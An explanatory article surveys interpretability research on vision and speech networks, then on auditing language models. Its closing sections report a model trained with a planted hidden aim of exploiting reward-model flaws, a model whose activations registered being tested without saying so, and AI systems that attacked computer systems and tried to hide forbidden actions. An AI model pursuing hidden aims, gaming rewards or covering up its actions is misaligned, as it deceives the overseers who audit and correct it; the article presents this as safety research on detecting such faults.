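Other networks also often failed to recognize the metamers. The more often people recognized the metamers from a given layer, the more often other networks did, with a correlation of at least 0.86 for both vision and hearing. Each network apparently ignores some differences that affect recognition by both people and other networks. This limits what we can learn from a label on a late layer, because a pattern of activations that occurs whenever someone says "about" can also occur for a hiss that no listener would take for a word.

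Feather and colleagues point out that passing the test would prove little, because a network that copied its input would pass. Each person may also have metamers that nobody else would recognize. Researchers can't check this because they would need the same access to a brain that they have to a network.

### Labels for speech and for other sounds

One advantage of speech over photographs is that linguists already have a short list of its parts, called phonemes. A program called a forced aligner can use a recording and its transcript to find when each phoneme occurs. Photographs have no such list, so Zhou and colleagues had to assemble their own list of visual concepts.

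In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (Reid, 2023), the units of the smallest version of Whisper often matched this inventory. Reid ran 10,000 two-second clips through the network and amplified the sound around the moment a unit was most active. Of the first 50 units in one layer, 37 responded to a speech sound such as "m", "th" or "w". Two responded to noise and one to a microphone being switched on. Reid did not label the other ten.

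Reid also listened to clips that activated the units less strongly. One unit responded to "sh", "ch" and "j" at different strengths, and another to both "c" and "g". Reid calls these units polysemantic, but the sounds are closely related. The mouth makes "sh", "ch" and "j" in nearly the same place, and a hard "c" differs from a hard "g" mainly in whether the vocal cords vibrate. Because they respond to similar sounds, these units are more like a detector for curves at several angles than the GoogLeNet unit that responds to both cats and cars.

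Most sounds other than speech have no such inventory. *AND* (Audio Network Dissection; Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) labels units in networks that classify everyday sounds, such as dripping water and mooing cows. A captioning model describes each recording, and a language model summarizes the captions of the recordings that activate a unit most. The program then removes any point that also appears in the summary for the recordings that activate the unit least. If every recording is clear, for example, it removes "clear sound" because that doesn't distinguish the recordings that activate the unit.

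One version of the method correctly named all 50 units in the last layer of a network called AST, where each unit stands for a known class. Hidden units were harder, and the summaries for 120 units scored 3.49 for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues gave these ratings themselves, after earlier results from online workers were unsatisfactory. They suspect that most people find it very hard to describe what a group of sounds has in common. People did much better with VGG's photographs, although those tests usually asked them to choose a matching picture, not to describe one.

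Wu and colleagues also removed units according to their labels, the stricter test that Bau and colleagues did not run on VGG-16. In AST, removing the units labelled with a class lowered the score for that class by 10.7 on average and the scores for other classes by 6.8. Removing a similar number of random units lowered both by 13.5. The labelled units therefore matter somewhat more to their own class, but they are not a separate mechanism for it. In a network that had learned mostly from unlabelled sound, the drops for the labelled class and for other classes were almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.55.

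*Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) names audio units by looking for concepts that distinguish recordings that activate a unit above 60 per cent of its maximum from those that activate it below 20 per cent. It ignores the recordings in between, so its labels may not fit a unit's moderate responses. *Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear* (2026) scores units instead of naming them, based on how much more strongly they respond to a recording than to noise of the same length and average strength.

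### Heat maps that people can play

A heat map of a spectrogram is of little use to someone who can't read the spectrogram. A program can turn the map into sound by multiplying each strength in the spectrogram by the map's value at that point:

```
              spectrogram      heat map       product
high pitch      6    6         0     0        0    0
low pitch       2    8         0.5   1        1    8
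```

It then combines the product with the phases from the original recording to make a waveform. Here the high tone disappears, and the listener hears mainly the low tone in the second column. A listener would easily notice the mistake if a network labeled a street recording "siren" and the playable map contained only birdsong.

A playable map can also seem more convincing than it should, because everything in it comes from the original recording and even a poor map may leave a word that listeners can understand. The heat maps that only traced the outline of a bird had the same problem. Scrambling the network's weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did, would help show whether what people hear depends on the network.

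### What probes find in Whisper

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to test whether they contain a particular piece of information. It doesn't require anyone to listen to a unit, and it can find information spread over many units. *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2017) noted that nobody had yet thoroughly analysed the hidden layers of networks that turn speech directly into text.

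Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, trained probes on a large version of Whisper. It has an encoder with 32 layers, which processes the sound, and a decoder with 32 layers, which writes the text. These were the best results for the encoder:

| What the probe had to identify | Best layer | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the speaker was a man or a woman | 25 | 94.6% | about 50% |
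| Whether the recording was clean or noisy | 27 | 90.0% | about 50% |
| Which of four English accents the speaker had | 22 | 97.0% | about 25% |

These results seem to contradict the work on Jasper, in which information about the speaker faded with depth. But Ghiasi and colleagues looked at single units, while a probe combines all the activations in a layer. A layer can encode the speaker's sex even if none of its units responds only to men. The networks also differ, and Whisper was trained on more tasks than Jasper.

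Probes show that a network's activations contain information, but not that the network uses it. Whisper sometimes produces fluent sentences for recordings that contain no speech. Glazer and colleagues trained probes on its decoder to distinguish these recordings from speech, and the probes in layers 10 to 28 were always right. Whisper produced words even though its decoder's activations contained the information that nobody was speaking.

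To find out what Whisper does use, the researchers replaced the activations of one component at a time. In one experiment they made 700 synthetic sentences with an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where "white rice" would make more sense. Whisper wrote the more plausible word in 153 of them. Replacing a component's activations with those for white noise restored the spoken word in 136 of these cases, and 130 could be corrected by replacing activations in the encoder alone. This suggests that the encoder already favours plausible words, although people often assume that it deals only with sound. But the researchers tried every component, so some of the corrections may have happened by chance.

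The evidence about repetition is stronger. Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase over and over, for example when a speaker says "hey" ten times. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 recordings likely to cause this and changed parts of the decoder. Only changes to cross-attention, the step in which the decoder takes in information from the encoder, had a measurable effect. Changing this step in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76 per cent of cases. Each layer's cross-attention has 20 parallel parts, called heads, and changing a single head in layer 18 stopped the repetition in 78 per cent of cases.

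Glazer and colleagues also passed the activations of earlier encoder layers straight to the decoder, a method they call the *encoder lens*. Up to about layer 22, the output was mostly empty or just punctuation. From layer 20 to layer 27, it was sometimes a fluent sentence that began correctly and then went wrong. For example, a recording that began "Yes, I need repose" became "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". Around layer 30 the text often repeated itself, and only the last two layers gave good transcripts. The output is easy to read, but the decoder never received such activations in training, so the wrong words in the example may come from the decoder's own tendencies and not from anything in layer 26.

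Reid's experiments show that the encoder stores words close to the time at which they were spoken. Its last layer has 1,500 positions for 30 seconds of sound. Replacing the 25 positions for one half-second with those for silence removed "answer hot questions" from a transcript and left the rest unchanged. This alignment with time makes it much easier to match activations with phonemes.

### Sparse autoencoders for speech

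Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed list of features for speech networks in *AudioSAE*. They trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of small versions of Whisper and HuBERT, a model that learned from unlabelled speech. Each autoencoder has 6,144 features, about 50 of which are active at a time.

Aparin and colleagues used a forced aligner to label items with phonemes. An item received a phoneme's label if that phoneme was present in more than half of the moments when the item was active. In a test on 1,000 recordings, at least one active item had the correct label at 92 per cent of moments for Whisper and 89 per cent for HuBERT. The test is lenient, because dozens of items can be active at once and wrong labels don't lower the score.

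Other items responded to laughter, whispering or sighs, and two in HuBERT marked the beginning and end of speech. The researchers also used a captioning model and a language model to describe items automatically. This produced fitting descriptions such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping", but an item for the sound "ba" was described as "a man is speaking". The captioning model had learned mainly from music and everyday sounds, so it missed the details of speech that a phoneme label captures. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) relates items to the measurable properties of pitch, loudness and timbre instead of using captions.

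An item labelled with a phoneme may contain only part of it. Aparin and colleagues used recordings of people saying letters of the alphabet and removed the items that best identified "A". They had to remove 1,152 items, or 19 per cent of the list, before the letter was almost unrecognizable from the activations. The other vowels remained recognizable until more than 27 per cent of the list was gone. The vowels are therefore partly separate, but each is spread over hundreds of items. In text models, removing a few dozen items can erase a concept.

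The lists also vary between training runs. Aparin and colleagues report that more than half of the items have a match in a second run, but this is true only of the later layers. In HuBERT, the share was 7 per cent in the first layer and 70 per cent in the tenth. Between HuBERT and Whisper, no more than 3 per cent of items matched in any layer the paper lists. This is evidence against the claim in *Zoom In* that similar features form in different networks, at least for two speech networks trained so differently.

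Aparin and colleagues then used the items to make Whisper detect speech less often where there was none. They found the 100 items that best predicted these false alarms and shifted their strengths in the opposite direction. On three collections of recordings without speech, the average rate of false alarms fell from 37 to 11 per cent, while the share of wrong words in transcripts of ordinary speech rose only from 5.1 to 5.5 per cent. When they tripled the shift, the false alarms almost disappeared, but the share of wrong words rose to 98.4 per cent. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) also uses sparse autoencoders to address this fault.

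## What the understanding has been used for

Aparin and colleagues reduced Whisper's false alarms by adjusting 100 features, although nobody understands the rest of the network. Practical results like this are a good way to judge partial understanding, because it is easier to check whether someone has found or fixed a fault than whether a convincing label or picture is correct.

### Finding planted faults

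Nobody has a list of VGG's faults, so it is hard to tell how many of them an inspection tool would find. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided this problem by planting 12 faults, known as trojans, in a ResNet-50. Each trojan makes the network give a particular wrong answer in response to a particular trigger. To create the trojans, they trained the network further on ImageNet photographs, a few of which they had altered or mislabelled.

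| Type of trigger | Photographs changed for each trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the photograph | 1 in 3,000 | A smiley face gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A texture applied by style transfer | 1 in 3,000 | Elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| An object already in the photograph | About 1 in 1,500 | A fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

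Casper and colleagues first tried 16 heat-map methods on this network and on a VGG-19 with planted faults. They used photographs containing a pasted trigger and measured how well each map matched the trigger's position. Most methods barely outperformed a simple edge detector, if at all. The test was also easier than searching for an unknown fault, because someone doing that wouldn't have photographs of the trigger.

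The researchers then tested nine methods that create pictures from scratch to show what leads to the wrong answer. For each trigger, 100 people saw ten pictures from one method and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together. Guessing would score 12.5 per cent, and no single method brought people above 50 per cent. The combination did best, though not by a significant margin. No method helped much with the textures.

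Feature visualization that built its pictures from waves, as Olah and colleagues had done, had no convincing success. Pictures of the hidden units that contributed most to the wrong answer were less helpful than pictures of the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognizes a trigger through a pattern across many units, and that pictures of single units mostly show irrelevant things. The most successful methods came from research on adversarial examples and search directly for something that causes the mistake, without explaining how the network makes it.

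Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, because networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly. People looking for a real fault also have no list of eight options to choose from.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest based on the same network. One challenge was to help people identify the 12 triggers more than 49 per cent of the time, the best earlier score. One team set a new record by training an image generator to make patches that cause the wrong answer. The other challenge was to identify four secret triggers, all everyday objects. Entrants knew which wrong answers these triggers caused.

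| Wrong answer | Secret trigger | Correct guesses from five entries |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | 5 |
| Drum | Carrot | 3 |
| Coho salmon | Chair | 4 |
| Punching bag | Potted plant | 3 |

Two entries identified all four, the record-setting generator and a method called TextCAVs. TextCAVs needs only words, so a person can test an idea as soon as it comes to mind. It converts CLIP's code for a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the tested network's activations, then calculates how much a small step in that direction raises the score for "drum". *TextCAVs* (2024) reports that the method came third in the competition.

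To produce a list of suspects automatically, TextCAVs looked for words that affected the tampered network but not an ordinary one. The record-setting entry also compared the two networks. Having an ordinary network for comparison is a big advantage, but people looking for a fault that arose in normal training have no faultless copy to use.

### Finding faults nobody has mentioned

People in these tests knew that there was a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would alert people who had not been warned. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. For some networks, they added a misleading cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class.

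To confirm that a network relied on the cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if it then switched to the cue's class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time.

When an X-ray contained the tag, heat maps for the faulty networks marked it, but so did many maps for the normal networks. Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty networks' maps with the normal networks' maps on a similarity scale where identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. For hand X-rays with a tag, plain gradient maps scored 0.51 and guided backpropagation maps 0.68. A bright tag on a heat map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. When the X-rays had no tag, the maps gave no clear sign of the fault. The blurred background was hard to detect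 even for someone testing for it.

They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw heat maps, some saw how strongly named concepts affected the network's answer, and some saw which training pictures had influenced it most. A control group saw only the answers. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely".

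| What people saw | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warned about possible cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the faulty network only if they had been warned and could see the named concepts. Without a warning, heat maps and concepts made people one point less willing to recommend it, which suggests they were somewhat suspicious. But a rating of 3 means undecided, and many people would have accepted the network. The influential training pictures lowered the ratings of both networks equally, so they didn't help people tell the two apart.

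*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It compares explanations from networks that rely on a cue with explanations from networks that don't. The comparison can show that an explanation contains useful information, but a person examining a single network may still not notice it.

Grad-CAM did reveal an unexpected cue to Selvaraju and colleagues, whose network used faces to tell doctors from nurses. They could easily guess what a highlighted face might mean because sex is a familiar source of bias, but people are much less likely to think of a blurred background as a cue.

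### Changing how VGG-16 treats snow

People can sometimes correct a known fault without understanding the whole network. VGG-16 often fails to recognize vehicles on snowy roads. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, reduced these failures by making one of its layers treat snow as road. They adapted a method that Bau and colleagues developed for image generators.

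The edit needed only one example. Santurkar and colleagues took a photograph of a police van, marked the road, and made a copy with snow covering it. They ran both versions through the network and, at the positions of the road, recorded the chosen layer's input for the snowy version and its output for the original. They then changed the layer's weights so that the snowy input would produce the original output.

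Here is a made-up layer with two inputs and two outputs. Suppose that an ordinary road produces the output (4, 0):

```
weights before      weights after
    1   2               4   2
    3   1               0   1

              input         output before    output after
snow        (1.0, 0.0)       (1.0, 3.0)       (4.0, 0.0)
wheel       (0.0, 1.0)       (2.0, 1.0)       (2.0, 1.0)
white fur   (0.6, 0.8)       (2.2, 2.6)       (4.0, 0.8)
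```

After the edit, snow produces the same output as a road, and the output for a wheel does not change. But the output for white fur does change, because its input overlaps with the input for snow. Overlapping features therefore make it harder to edit one without changing others. The real method limits these unwanted changes by accounting for the inputs the layer usually receives.

The edited VGG-16 made fewer mistakes on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, although the example showed only a police van. Ordinary further training on the same example did not help. Santurkar and colleagues checked for side effects on the 246 ImageNet test photographs that contained snow. Accuracy fell from 92.27 to 91.05 per cent, a difference of three photographs.

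In a larger test, a program changed parts of photographs, for example by giving wheels a wooden texture. With three examples from one class, editing often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Further training helped the class in the examples but usually caused more errors than it fixed in the others. The comparison excluded settings that lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.25 percentage points, so it could not have shown large side effects.

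The edit worked better when it covered the whole image instead of just the changed part. Santurkar and colleagues think this helps preserve how the layer treats everything else. This result also means that "snow now counts as road" is only a rough description of what the new weights do.

The altered photographs also showed that VGG-16 relies on surroundings to recognize some objects. When the program changed the grass, accuracy on croquet balls fell by 25 per cent, while accuracy on collies stayed the same. The network also relied on a dress to recognize a groom and on a person to recognize a tench, which is consistent with BagNets using fingers to recognize a tench.

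Someone still has to choose the edit and decide whether it makes sense. Treating snow as road helps a model recognize vehicles, but it could hurt recognition of a class that people can identify only by its snow. Santurkar and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the same method to plant a fault in a model.

### Proving something about VGG-16 without understanding it

A formal proof can establish how VGG-16 will behave on images that nobody has tried, without explaining what any unit detects. A proof of *robustness* starts from one photograph and a limit, ε, on how far its numbers may change:

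```
For every image in which
    each chosen number differs from the photograph's by at most ε, and
    all the other numbers stay the same,
the original class has a higher score than every other class.
```

There are far too many of these images to test one by one, so a verifier instead works out a range for every activation. Here is an example with one input, x, and two units, where the answer is "fox" as long as b − a is above zero:

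```
x             a = max(0, x - 3)    b = max(0, x - 2)    b - a
4 to 6             1 to 3               2 to 4          -1 to 3
4 to 4.5           1 to 1.5             2 to 2.5         0.5 to 1.5
```

The difference is always 1, but the first row doesn't prove this because the calculation treats a and b as if they could vary independently. The second row covers a smaller range of x and proves that the answer is "fox" there. Repeating the calculation for 4.5 to 5, 5 to 5.5 and 5.5 to 6 completes the proof. More advanced verifiers also track how the units depend on the input, which tightens the ranges. But the ranges still tend to widen from layer to layer, and splitting the input range takes time.

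Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes its VGG-16 test, with 18 statements to prove or disprove. Some allow changes to a single pixel, and others to the whole image. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, since a wrong proof could be worse than none.

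*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) reports proofs of 14 of the 18 statements and counterexamples to two. No tool settled the other two. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of that year's statements. Twelve took less than 18 seconds each, and the four slowest took 17 to 18 minutes. None of the other three tools listed proved more than 13. The two sets of statements must differ, because two of those from 2022 were false.

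If a statement covers the whole image, ε has to be very small. VGG-16 mistook a boxer for an airliner after changes that people wouldn't notice, so a statement that allowed such changes would be false. The 2026 competition's test for small vision transformers allows each number to change by 1/255, or one brightness level. A person would hardly notice that change, and it is much smaller than the difference between two photographs of the same dog.

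Each of these proofs also covers only a single photograph and its close neighbours. A proof would still hold if the network had the right answer for a bad reason, such as a mouse next to a mousetrap. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a very close case could turn out differently in practice.

Verifiers have at least become easier to build. Anthropic's Claude wrote most of vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, and two researchers at Stony Brook University directed the work over two months.

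### Looking for hidden aims in language models

In a language model, the fault may be a hidden aim. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, planted one to test whether auditors could detect it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. The researchers taught a model about supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also exploited flaws that it had been taught about but not trained to exploit.

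Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three discovered its aim. Their methods included studying features from sparse autoencoders, searching the training data and trying prompts that might expose the aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, failed. This supports Casper, Ezell and colleagues' view that auditors need more than black-box access. But the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the exercise doesn't show how much they gained from looking inside the model.

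Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, provide better evidence on this point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the descriptions, and could succeed even without the model's training data. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method also revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed these cases with other methods.

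Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that even single units can help an auditor find behaviours that further training has hidden. They compared the units of several models before and after the training. They also examined methods meant to make a model forget dangerous information about hacking. Most of the methods seemed to hide the information instead of removing it, which someone who tested only the model's answers could easily miss.

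### Sparse features and simple probes

Many practical tasks require a program to detect something specific, such as a harmful request. A probe trained on labelled examples can do this. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a comparison of ordinary probes with probes that could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. Both detected harmful requests similar to those in their training data. The ordinary probes also worked almost perfectly on unfamiliar kinds of request, while the sparse ones did noticeably worse on them.

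In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested harder conditions, including few examples and wrong labels. Sparse features sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on individual tasks, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, single units detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

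These comparisons favour probes partly because the researchers already knew what to detect. A probe for harmful requests won't reveal that a model tends to put chocolate in recipes. Sparse features and written descriptions can suggest something that nobody thought to label, which is what an auditor needs.

### Ambitious and practical aims

Results like these led some researchers to change their goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It would now choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measure its progress on them by experiment.

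*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognize when it was being tested. Simple steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, worked better than the more complex methods. Nanda concluded that researchers should test their methods on tasks connected to a concrete safety goal, instead of aiming to understand a model completely.

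Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does basic research.

One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may no longer reveal a problem. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out what was happening inside the model in these cases, and they can't wait for a complete theory of neural networks.

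Nick Cammarata, who led the study of GoogLeNet's curve detectors and now works at the AI company Goodfire, is more hopeful about understanding whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from 2026, he argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, including the unit that responds to cats and cars. He thinks GoogLeNet's late layers were hard to interpret mainly because of flaws in its architecture, and that weak tools made the problem worse. With ordinary improvements to the design but the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the units in the last layer easy to interpret. If he is right, researchers can study a network's units directly, without first using a sparse autoencoder to untangle them.

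Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and whether it holds depends largely on what counts as easy to interpret. Even the best short labels in Oikarinen and colleagues' test left most of a unit's behaviour unexplained. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive paid particular attention to Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire.

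The experiments so far favour practical tools for problems that people can already describe. Santurkar and colleagues needed only one example to change how VGG-16 treats snow, and a probe needs only labelled data. The case for ambitious reverse engineering rests on faults that nobody has thought of. A practical tool may find some of them, but finding no more doesn't mean that none are left. A complete account of a network could in principle show whether any remain, but no one has produced one even for VGG-16, and people who need to decide soon whether a model is safe can't count on having one in time.
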